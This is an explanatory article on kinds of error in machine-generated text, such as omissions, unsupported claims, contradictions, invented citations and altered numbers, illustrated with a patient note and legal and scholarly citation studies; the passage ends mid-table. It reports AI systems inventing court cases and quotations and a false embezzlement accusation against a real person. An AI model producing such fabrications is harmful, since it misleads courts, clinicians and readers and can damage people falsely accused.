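# Kinds of misinformation in machine-generated text and the different risks each one poses

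## What kinds of error can a text generator make?

A text generator is a computer system that writes prose in answer to a question or from material someone gives it. Most generators today are large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to predict the next word. People use them to summarise records, look up points of law and medicine, and catch up on the news. The prose tends to read smoothly even when it is wrong, and different kinds of error can affect readers in quite different ways.

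Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. For example, a bad summary of a medical record can mislead a nurse by accident. A text can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Latent Causal Void* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, points out that misinformation can deceive by leaving things out as well as by making things up, an idea that philosophers of deception have long studied.

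A text generator's errors are usually called "hallucinations". The term loosely means generated content that is false or unsupported, but researchers disagree on what it covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the first authors, and 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucinations from answers in which a model admits doubt. Four had done so in their own work. Because researchers use the word inconsistently, it is easier to start from the errors themselves.

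### One note and four bad summaries

Take a short note from a patient's record, invented for the purpose:

> Drug A: 5 mg once a day.
> Allergy: penicillin.
> Follow-up appointment: 12 March.

A hospital asks a text generator to turn a note about a patient into a summary for the patient's next doctor. The note is the *source*, meaning the document, record or data that the generated text should report. The summary can go wrong in at least four ways.

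| Summary | Error | What it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Takes 5 mg of drug A once a day. Follow-up on 12 March." | Omission | The doctor, seeing no allergy, prescribes penicillin. |
| "Takes 5 mg of drug A once a day and is tolerating it well. Allergic to penicillin. Follow-up on 12 March." | Unsupported claim | The doctor does not ask about side effects. |
| "Takes 50 mg of drug A once a day. Allergic to penicillin. Follow-up on 12 March." | Contradiction | The patient gets ten times the dose. |
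| "Takes 5 mg of drug A once a day. Allergic to penicillin. Continue drug A at 50 mg a day until follow-up on 12 March." | Self-contradiction | Whoever gives the drug has to guess, or stop and find out. |

An *omission* leaves out information that the reader needs for the purpose at hand. Every summary leaves things out, so whether a gap is an error depends on what the reader will use the summary for. If the reader were a receptionist booking appointments, leaving out the allergy would not be an error. *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summarisation, counts a source sentence as an omission when it is important and the summary does not cover it, which still requires someone to decide what is important.

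An *unsupported claim* is a statement that the source neither states nor implies. It may be true or false. Applying this definition takes judgment. Under the annotation guide in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), annotators mark a follow-up appointment with a cardiologist as an error if the hospital record doesn't mention one. They accept "Please take your medications as prescribed", which is also missing from the record, because it is general medical advice. An *invented source* is a special case in which a citation, quotation, court case or linked page does not exist.

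A *contradiction* conflicts with the source, for example by changing a number or reversing a finding. A *self-contradiction* is a conflict within one answer, or between answers to the same question. The two overlap. The note contains only one dose, so a summary with two different doses must also contradict the note. An attentive reader can notice the conflict between 5 mg and 50 mg without seeing the note, but 50 mg on its own would look like any other dose.

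Unsupported claims and contradictions, including self-contradictions, are *errors of commission*, meaning that the text contains something wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, notes that a checker can cite the offending text for an error of commission but has nothing to cite for an omission.

These labels don't determine an error's *severity*, meaning how bad the consequences would be if someone acted on it. Researchers have built separate scales for that. Leaving the follow-up date out of a summary is also an omission, but usually a less serious one than leaving out the allergy. Some schemes still use the category to estimate risk. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking hospital discharge summaries, ranks seven error types by clinical risk, and the top three all involve direct conflict with documented clinical facts. That ranking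 is a reasonable first guess for wrong doses and wrong diagnoses, but a missing allergy could do as much harm.

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

A generated sentence can be wrong by two standards. *Faithfulness* is agreement between the text and its source, and *factuality* is agreement between the text and the world. The two usually go together, but *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test for hallucination, identifies both cases in which they differ. Content can be correct but unsupported by the source, or supported by the source but factually wrong.

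We can easily construct both cases from the patient note. Suppose that the patient really takes 5 mg and is tolerating the drug well, and that the clerk who typed the note got the date wrong and the appointment is on 21 March.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the note** | "Takes 5 mg of drug A once a day." | "Follow-up on 12 March." The summary repeats the clerk's mistake. |
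| **Not faithful to the note** | "Is tolerating it well." Nothing in the note supports this, but it happens to be so. | "Takes 50 mg of drug A once a day." |

The unsupported remark is true only by luck. The generator didn't get it from the note and could make the same remark about a patient who is doing badly. The wrong date has the opposite problem, since it matches the note but is false. Anyone who checks the summary against the note will accept it, and only a call to the clinic would reveal the mistake.

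The standard for judging an answer depends on the task, so researchers who work on different tasks can disagree about the same answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

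Their remedy is to make evaluators state three assumptions: a reference world (whatever counts as the truth for this task), a view (the part of that world available to the model), and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, and C(*y*) the set of separate factual claims in the output. Given the evaluator's assumptions, a truth function T(*x*, *c*) labels each claim *c* true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if T(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in C(*y*).

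This definition resolves the Holmes dispute, because the two researchers have chosen different reference worlds. But with the note as the reference world, it doesn't catch all four bad summaries. It correctly rejects the 50 mg summary and the one with two doses. The claim "is tolerating it well" comes out as unknown, which doesn't count as a hallucination on this definition unless the evaluator stipulates that whatever the note lacks is false. The summary that drops the allergy passes outright, because C(*y*) contains no claim about allergies to test.

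The two-by-two table also does not cover omissions, because it sorts only the sentences a generator wrote, by faithfulness and factuality. Every sentence in the summary that leaves out the allergy is faithful to the note, but such an omission can still harm a reader.

### The older split: intrinsic and extrinsic

Much of the literature uses another pair of terms, *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucination, whose meanings have changed. The terms became standard in research on summarisation after Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, for *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), asked people to mark up one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. Originally, an intrinsic hallucination was one that misrepresents material in the document, and an extrinsic hallucination was one that adds material a reader could not infer from the document.

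One news article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A system summarizing the article wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This was an intrinsic hallucination, because Khan, London and the office of mayor are all in the article, but the article doesn't say that Khan had been mayor. "Nigel Goldsmith" was an extrinsic hallucination, because the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. "2016" was also extrinsic, because the article doesn't mention the year of the election, even though 2016 is correct.

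The team sampled 500 articles and had three annotators judge each summary. The four systems they assessed were early by today's standards, and between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained hallucinated words that all three annotators had marked. The same was true of 76.9% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written, so the professionals did no better than the machines by a plain count of hallucinations.

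This is because the journalists' "summaries" were really the opening sentences of the articles, where journalists put background that they do not repeat further down. These additions were presumably true, though the team assumed this without checking. The team did check the machines' additions and found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Those rates are no guide to current generators, but the study still shows that one label can cover both a reporter's background knowledge and a politician who does not exist.

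Maynez and colleagues concluded that hallucinations in a summary are acceptable if they improve it and it stays factual. That seems right for a news digest but badly wrong for a patient's record, since the next doctor will take the summary as an account of what somebody observed and wrote down.

Later papers kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed their definitions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) follows what is now the common usage, in which an intrinsic error contradicts the source and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it. Its example of an extrinsic error is an answer that names the right author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797, a detail that may well be true but is missing from the reference text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) instead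 defines extrinsic errors as inconsistent with the training data or with reality, so a true addition such as "2016" would no longer qualify. It also counts a summary that omits crucial details as an intrinsic error.

The 2020 scheme would probably classify the tenfold dose error as extrinsic, judging by its treatment of "Nigel", because "50 mg" appears nowhere in the note. In today's common usage, the error is clearly intrinsic because it contradicts the note. Anyone who compares "extrinsic" rates from papers of different years may therefore be comparing opposite things.

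### How current schemes divide the field

Most recent schemes have many more than two categories. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to detect, locate and correct hallucinations, offers one of the more complete schemes, with 11 types. Seven are failures of faithfulness: doing the wrong task, ignoring a requirement of the task, contradicting the input, adding baseless information, omitting information, contradicting oneself, and writing incoherently. Four are failures of factuality: misremembering a fact, combining facts wrongly, inventing an entity, and attributing invented words or deeds to a real entity.

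The scheme counts omission as an error only when the task requires a complete and accurate rendering of the input. The scheme's example is a request to correct the spelling in "The dog barked loudley at it's foe." The answer "The dog barked loudly" is an omission because it leaves out the foe. If the answer turns the foe into a squirrel on a nearby branch, the error is baseless information. Omissions are harder to judge in summaries, because a good summary is supposed to leave things out. The missing allergy is an error under this scheme only if someone has already decided that allergies belong to the core of the note.

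The same scheme is so broad that it includes errors that seem unlikely to mislead anyone. For example, it counts a pancake recipe that lists a quarter cup of milk twice as structural incoherence.

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark errors in 4,000 Arabic answers that one model, Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, wrote to questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography. Their scheme has five broad types of error (wrong facts, wrong evidence, wrong reasoning, invented content, and no usable answer) and about twenty finer ones, including unsupported claims, numeric errors, fabricated sources and self-contradictions. The mix of errors varied greatly by subject. In science, 92.6% of the marked errors were wrong facts, while in Islamic knowledge, 60.9% were wrong evidence, which includes claims attached to the wrong verse or authority. The scheme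 has no category for omissions.

The table shows how three of these approaches would classify the four bad summaries. The Arabic scheme is for answers to questions, so its column applies to summaries only by analogy.

| Bad summary | Xu and colleagues | Bekhouche and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the allergy | Information omission | No category | Not a hallucination |
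| Adds "is tolerating it well" | Baseless information | Unsupported claim | Unknown, so not a hallucination |
| Changes 5 mg to 50 mg | Contradiction with input | Numeric error | Hallucination |
| Gives two doses | Contradiction within output | Self-contradiction | Hallucination |

Only the first column has a category for every error, and even there the fit is imperfect. Its annotation rules for a contradiction within the output require the output to be consistent with the input, but a summary that gives two doses can't be consistent with a note that gives one. Similar problems arose in practice. Xu and colleagues built their test set by having GPT-4o insert errors of a chosen type into correct texts, and two annotators judged only about two thirds of the sampled items to be clean examples of that type. One of their detection models, built on Qwen2.5-14B, noticeably confused contradictions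 of the input with contradictions within the output.

Many schemes leave omission out, probably in part because annotators typically work by highlighting the words that are wrong. Bekhouche and colleagues, for example, ask for the shortest stretch of the answer that fully identifies the error, but a missing allergy appears nowhere in the answer. Xu and colleagues get around this by highlighting the lost words in the input instead of the output. The medical checking system in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) looks for the place where a missing warning belongs. Two studies of mental health chatbots avoid the problem by measuring omission separately. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) has a model give each reply two scores from 1 to 10, one for hallucination and one for omission. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations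 and Omissions* (2026) calls omission an often "silent" failure and argues that evaluators should treat it as a primary safety outcome.

A scheme for classifying errors needs to record omissions, even if it doesn't call them hallucinations. Otherwise, a summary that leaves out a patient's allergy but is otherwise accurate would get a perfect score. There is a fair case for reserving "hallucination" for things a generator wrote, because it is odd to call a gap a hallucination and no answer can contain everything.

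Even where schemes cover the same kinds of error, their labels differ. Belikova and Rykov compared the label sets of many test datasets. A statement that conflicts with its source is "Conflict" in RAGTruth, "Contradictory Hallucination" in ANAH and "Unwanted Intrinsic" in FaithBench. An unsupported addition is "Baseless Information" in RAGTruth, "Out-of-Article" in FRANK, and either "Invented" or "Unverifiable" in FAVA-Bench. Belikova and Rykov describe the correspondences as many-to-many, because what a label covers depends on the task, the evidence available to the annotators and the rules they followed. None of the label sets they spell out has a label for omission. News organisations have their own lists, including the one that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union use for AI answers about the news.

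Kim and colleagues classify errors across all these categories by whether the model would have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. They call an error a semantic illusion if some rephrasing, with no added hints, brings out the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. The distinction is useful to engineers because semantic illusions turned out to be far easier to fix, but it doesn't help a doctor whose summary contains the wrong dose.

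Some datasets, including HaluEval and SHROOM, label each text only as hallucinated or not, so a changed dose and an invented remark about side effects get the same label. If the two errors are equally common in the data, a detector that catches every changed dose but no invented remarks will find as many hallucinations as one that does the reverse.

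## How does an unsupported claim or an invented source mislead?

An unsupported claim misleads because it looks the same as a supported one. In the patient summary, "is tolerating it well" has the same tone as "takes 5 mg of drug A once a day", and the next doctor can't tell that only the dose came from the note. A nurse who had never asked about side effects would probably not write that the patient was tolerating the drug, so doctors are used to reading such a remark as a sign that somebody asked. But a language model produces both phrases by predicting likely words.

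A citation makes a claim seem better supported. Until recently, a person who cited a court case had usually found it first, so readers came to treat a reference as evidence that someone had looked the matter up. A language model can write a reference without finding a source. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes invented references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone checks. If an invented reference passes peer review, it remains in the literature as a claim that a particular finding exists, and later authors may copy it.

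### Which check exposes which error

The US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, as the Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI tools for legal research, uses this statement to show how an answer can be right and still lack proper support. The table builds on this example and adds an invented case.

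| What the answer offers for the statement | Problem | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No source | Fresh research, since the answer gives the reader nowhere to start |
| A case that does not exist | Invented source | Looking the case up |
| *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning | Real source that does not support the claim | Reading the case |

Looking a case up takes seconds. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs a service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. The service wouldn't flag a brief that misstates *Miranda*, because *Miranda* exists. In the project's guide, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) lists only one remedy for a misstated case, reading it carefully. Hicks also warns of cases that supported the point until a later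 court overturned them. To catch those, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks what later courts have done with a decision.

Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a check in a commercial citator. A lawyer who only skims the case may also miss the error, and may even be reassured to see that the case concerns a related area of law.

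Where readers expect citations, an unsupported claim is in a way less misleading than one with an invented source, because readers can see that no evidence is given. A patient summary has no footnotes because the doctor assumes that all of it comes from the record, and that assumption extends to an invented remark about side effects. Comparing the summary line by line with the note it was based on can reveal the remark, though reviewers who do this still miss some additions.

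### Real sources that do not support the claim

Legal research companies have tried to prevent invented cases with *retrieval-augmented generation*. The system searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the user's question, so the model can write its answer from the documents instead of from memory. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant companies in the American market, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its product.

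Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three AI legal research products and marked the answers by hand. The products were LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. Each product hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and with proper support, and the Westlaw product answered 42% that way. Ask Practical Law AI either gave no useful answer or cited nothing for its main claims on more than 60% of the questions.

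The article came out in a law journal in 2025, but its results are for products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test. The article's percentages therefore shouldn't be read as rates for the tools lawyers use now. They also combine plain falsehoods with misused sources, so they don't show how common misused sources were.

A legal research tool can cite a real case and still mislead. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered a real case with a real citation, but a different judge had decided it and hardly anyone had ever cited it. They attributed this to the search step matching on superficial similarities, including a plaintiff named William Luther. In another test, the tool described the legal standard for abortion restrictions by citing a decision that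 was still in force. But the passage it relied on described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

If "hallucination-free" means only that the link leads to a real document, a tool could keep LexisNexis's promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question, as Magesh and colleagues note. They consider misused sources potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because to catch the error the user has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. That seems right for any single error. Whether misused sources do more harm overall depends on how common they are, which is much harder to measure.

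The problem has persisted beyond the 2024 products. In February 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that AI errors in court filings are now often false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks cites newer research in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside.

### Counting references that do not exist

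Invented references are much easier to count, because a work either exists or it doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from the preprint collections arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

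The team searched for each cited title in two large scholarly indexes, used a language model to remove references to non-academic works and clean up badly extracted titles, and then tried Google Scholar. Some real works still went unmatched, because indexes have gaps and software misreads titles. The team therefore measured the unmatched rate before language models came into wide use, found it fairly stable until late 2022, and counted only the excess over that baseline as invented. If 1% of references had gone unmatched before and 1.4% did now, an estimated 0.4% would be invented. This method keeps ordinary errors out of the total, but it can't show whether any particular reference is fake.

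By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44.

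Invented references are a problem even at a rate of 0.27%, or about one reference in 370, because of how they are distributed. Zhao and colleagues found relatively few papers full of fakes and many with one or two among dozens of real references. An editor can't solve this by rejecting a handful of bad papers, and a reader who spot-checks three references will probably find three real works and trust the rest.

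Existing safeguards catch only some invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't set out to audit reference lists. The team also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, where 85.3% of those references remained.

Some invented works have begun to appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works that other papers cite. This makes the simplest check, looking up the title, less reliable. A student who finds an entry for an invented title may conclude that the paper exists. These entries may also have lowered the team's own count of invented works, since the team accepted a title if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it.

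The audit is a poor measure of how often models invent references, because authors will have removed some before posting. Naser measured this more directly by asking ten models for scholarly references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models were small and mid-sized, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and answered without searching the web. Naser's software failed to confirm 29,028 of the 69,557 references, or about 42%. The unconfirmed share ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

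Those are the study's headline "hallucination rates", and they are too high. The software scored each reference from 0 to 100 by how closely its title, authors and year matched a record in one of three databases, and anything below 80 counted as a hallucination. Naser then sorted the failures by score:

| Type of unconfirmed reference | Best match score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably a real work | 65–79 | 58.3% |
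| Near miss, a garbled version of a real title | 50–64 | 31% |
| Distant chimera, loosely inspired by real work | 30–49 | 4.7% |
| Outright fabrication | Below 30 | 6.0% |

Most of the references counted as hallucinated probably pointed to real works. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of 75 from the top band, and it classified 71 as genuine. If we count that whole band as real, the overall failure rate falls from about 42% to about 17%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate falls from 56.8% to 22.8%, but GPT-5-mini's falls only from 11.4% to 9.3%. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from fivefold to about two and a half times.

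Whether a citation is garbled or invented matters to readers as well as to statisticians. A reader who searches for a garbled title may well find the real paper it refers to, but one who searches for an invented title will find nothing and may waste hours before concluding that the paper doesn't exist.

Naser also concludes that models invent references only when asked for them, because the models produced none in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't request any. But those prompts explicitly told the models not to cite papers, so the result shows only that the models followed an instruction. It isn't evidence of what they would do if a prompt didn't mention citations.

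Invented references tend not to recur across models. The databases confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one of the ten models gave, but 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Asking several models is therefore a reasonable way to filter a reading list, though it favours famous papers and can't show that a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

### Links that lead nowhere

Web search helps but doesn't solve the problem, even though a system can copy the address of a page it has just visited. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ten systems with web search and found that between 5% and 18% of each system's links didn't work.

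A broken link may once have led to a real page that has since disappeared. To separate such links from invented ones, the team looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed a link as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. By this test, 3.0% of the links from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search were invented, compared with 13.3% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro's "deep research" mode, which carries out many searches and writes a long report. The archive is incomplete, so a few of the links classed as invented may have led to real pages that it never saved.

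The deep research reports contained far more links than ordinary answers. Gemini's reports averaged 113 links per question and had the highest share of invented links in the test, though a reader might reasonably take such a long list as a sign of thoroughness. OpenAI's deep research agent also provided many links, but only 3.5% were invented. Most of its dead links were stale, which suggests that it had found real pages through an outdated index. All the dead links from four of OpenAI's simpler search models, including GPT-4.1, were classed as invented.

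In a second test, which used expert questions from 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine failed, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. Rao and colleagues didn't track how anyone used the medical answers, but patients and doctors have more reason than most people to follow a link.

This kind of error is unusually easy to fix. The team gave three models a small program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of broken links fell below 1% for all three, and for GPT-5.1 it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The fix works only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, ran the program but kept proposing links the program had flagged, sometimes through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

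A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Link checkers and citation lookups will remove the errors they can detect, such as invented sources, but they will leave any claims that misuse real ones. Readers may trust the remaining claims more than they should because every link works. None of these studies tests this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about calling an answer "verified" when software has only confirmed that its sources exist.

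### Courts and clients

The best-known case of invented sources is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, with quotations. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

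By November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had identified 2,334 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). His database covers dozens of countries, but most entries are American, partly because US court records are easier to obtain. A separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

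Charlotin doesn't think this is many cases, all things considered. His quarterly count had also begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

He may be right about invented cases, which better tools should prevent first. But the database includes only decisions in which a court noticed and addressed the problem, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate, and it leaves out errors that everyone missed. Social Science Space reported that, in the database's cases up to December 2025, invented citations were the most common type of error, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations. We would expect the same order if judges and opposing lawyers mostly catch errors that they can find by looking up a citation. The total could therefore fall while the number of real cases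 that lawyers misdescribe stays steady or even grows.

People who represent themselves account for most of the entries, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries in October and found 885 with self-represented people and 587 with lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. When lawyers had to pay, the median amount was $3,000, counting both fines and the other side's legal fees. Such sums are small for a law firm, but a person without a lawyer can lose the case. In one of the earliest entries, from Maine in 2023, a court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae and ordered the person to pay the other side's costs.

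Clients who have a lawyer can also suffer for an error they had no part in. One New York federal judge imposed "case-terminating sanctions" on a lawyer over false AI citations, which ended the case. The judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, as Law360 reported in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In New Mexico, a client's murder conviction was at stake when the lawyer's appeal used police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The state's highest court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

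Warnings don't always stop lawyers from citing cases that AI invented. An Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to a judge quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

### When the citation goes and the claim stays

Some lawyers who discover a fake source delete it but keep the sentence it was supposed to support. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case of November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the cases he had cited. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). He chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court made him pay $2,500 personally. An Oregon court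 was harsher in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Vaquill reports that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law, and that the court called this a coverup.

The courts were right to object, because deleting an invented source leaves the claim without a source and removes the reader's one clue that something was wrong. A proper correction requires checking whether anything supports the claim.

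In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report written for Australia's federal employment department. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a GPT-4o system, and the department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

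The department had paid for findings that it could trace to evidence. The recommendations may have been sound without the references, but someone reading the original review would have thought that the literature supported them. The refund compensated the department but not welfare recipients, who also had an interest in whether the review was well founded.

### People falsely accused

An unsupported claim about a person can harm them even if they never used the system. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He gave it a link to the complaint, and it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. The lawsuit did not involve Walters or embezzlement. Checking that the lawsuit existed would not have revealed the error, because the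 source was real but the account of its contents was invented.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. The court reasoned that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and his access to the real complaint. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. Riehl had quickly found that the accusation was false and never published it.

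The facts therefore favoured OpenAI about as much as they could. An employer who asked a chatbot about a job applicant might have no complaint to check the answer against and might hire someone else, and the applicant would probably never find out why.

### The objection that unsupported claims may be true

Many unsupported claims are true, and some are also useful. In *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2022), Cao, Dong and Cheung found that much of the information summarisers added beyond the source news articles agreed with what was known about the world. They argued that such additions can help by giving the reader background. For example, a summary that supplies a politician's first name or office may be better than one that sticks to the article. On this view, a system that deletes everything unsupported would also delete useful information.

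The objection is correct, and it is a good reason not to report all unsupported claims as false. But its force depends on how often the additions are true, which varies enormously. Maynez and colleagues found that the great majority of the machine additions they checked were wrong. Even if nine additions in ten were true, the false one would look the same as the others. The added background is therefore useful only to readers who can check it or for whom a mistake would matter little.

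An unsupported statement that a model adds to a patient's record is an error even if it happens to be true, because it leads the next doctor to believe that somebody asked about it when nobody did.

An invented source misleads even when the sentence citing it is true, because the citation falsely implies that the work exists and supports the sentence. Magesh and colleagues make a similar distinction. They class a correct answer without citations as incomplete, because it asserts nothing false, but they class a correct answer that cites *Miranda* for same-sex marriage as a hallucination.

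A generator could keep most of the benefit of its additions by labelling them, for example as "not in the record" or "general background". The doctor would then know to ask the patient, and the newspaper reader would still get the politician's first name.

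## How does a wrong number or another altered detail mislead?

An altered detail, unlike an invented claim, has a counterpart in the source. If a summary mentions an operation that the patient never had, a doctor who searches the record for it will find nothing. If the summary gives the wrong dose of a drug that the patient does take, a doctor who searches for the drug will find it. The value is the only error; the topic is right, the sentence has its usual form, and any citation leads to the right page.

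An altered detail is harder to suspect than an invented claim, but easier to prove wrong once someone checks. *CuraView*, a paper on checking discharge summaries, makes a similar distinction. A checker can only flag an invented event as suspicious, because nothing in the record directly contradicts it, whereas a wrong dose conflicts with a particular line. The paper's example is aspirin 81 mg rewritten as 325 mg. Both are standard tablet strengths in the United States, so neither looks odd on a medication list.

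### From 5 mg to 50 mg

In the running example, a nurse who trusted the summary with the altered dose would give the patient 50 mg of drug A a day instead of 5 mg. A sensible decision based on the wrong dose can also do harm. If the next doctor thinks 50 mg is too much for a frail patient and halves it, the new prescription will be for 25 mg, which is five times what the patient was taking before. Because a doctor has now prescribed that dose, anyone who later compares the tablets with the prescription will find that they match. The invented remark "is tolerating it well" might stop the doctor from asking a question, but no one would calculate a new dose from it.

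A pharmacist will probably query a mistaken dose of 50 mg if nobody takes more than 10 mg of the drug, but the number won't look wrong if some patients do take 50 mg.

Real notes contain both kinds of error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from a recording or transcript of a consultation. One note listed a temperature of 13.7°C, which no clinician would believe of a living patient. Another recorded a patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as 7.0%, when the transcript put it at about 7.7%. Many people with diabetes have an HbA1c of 7.0%, so a reader would have no reason to question the figure.

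Errors close to the truth are also harder for software to catch. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, built a program that checks AI answers about company accounts and tested it on answers from two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo. It caught about 90% of faulty claims overall, but only 71.4% of wrong values within 5% of the right one.

### When a small error crosses a cut-off

Many small errors make no difference to anyone, but a small error in a number matters when it moves the number across a cut-off that somebody is using.

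The T-score compares a patient's bone density with that of a healthy young adult. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) used a simplified rule under which a patient aged 50 or over has osteoporosis if the score is −2.5 or lower. Suppose a generator summarises the scans of three 60-year-olds and reports each score 0.2 too high.

| True score | Reported score | Correct conclusion | Reader's conclusion |
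|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | −1.4 | No osteoporosis | No osteoporosis |
| −2.6 | −2.4 | Osteoporosis | No osteoporosis |
| −3.4 | −3.2 | Osteoporosis | Osteoporosis |

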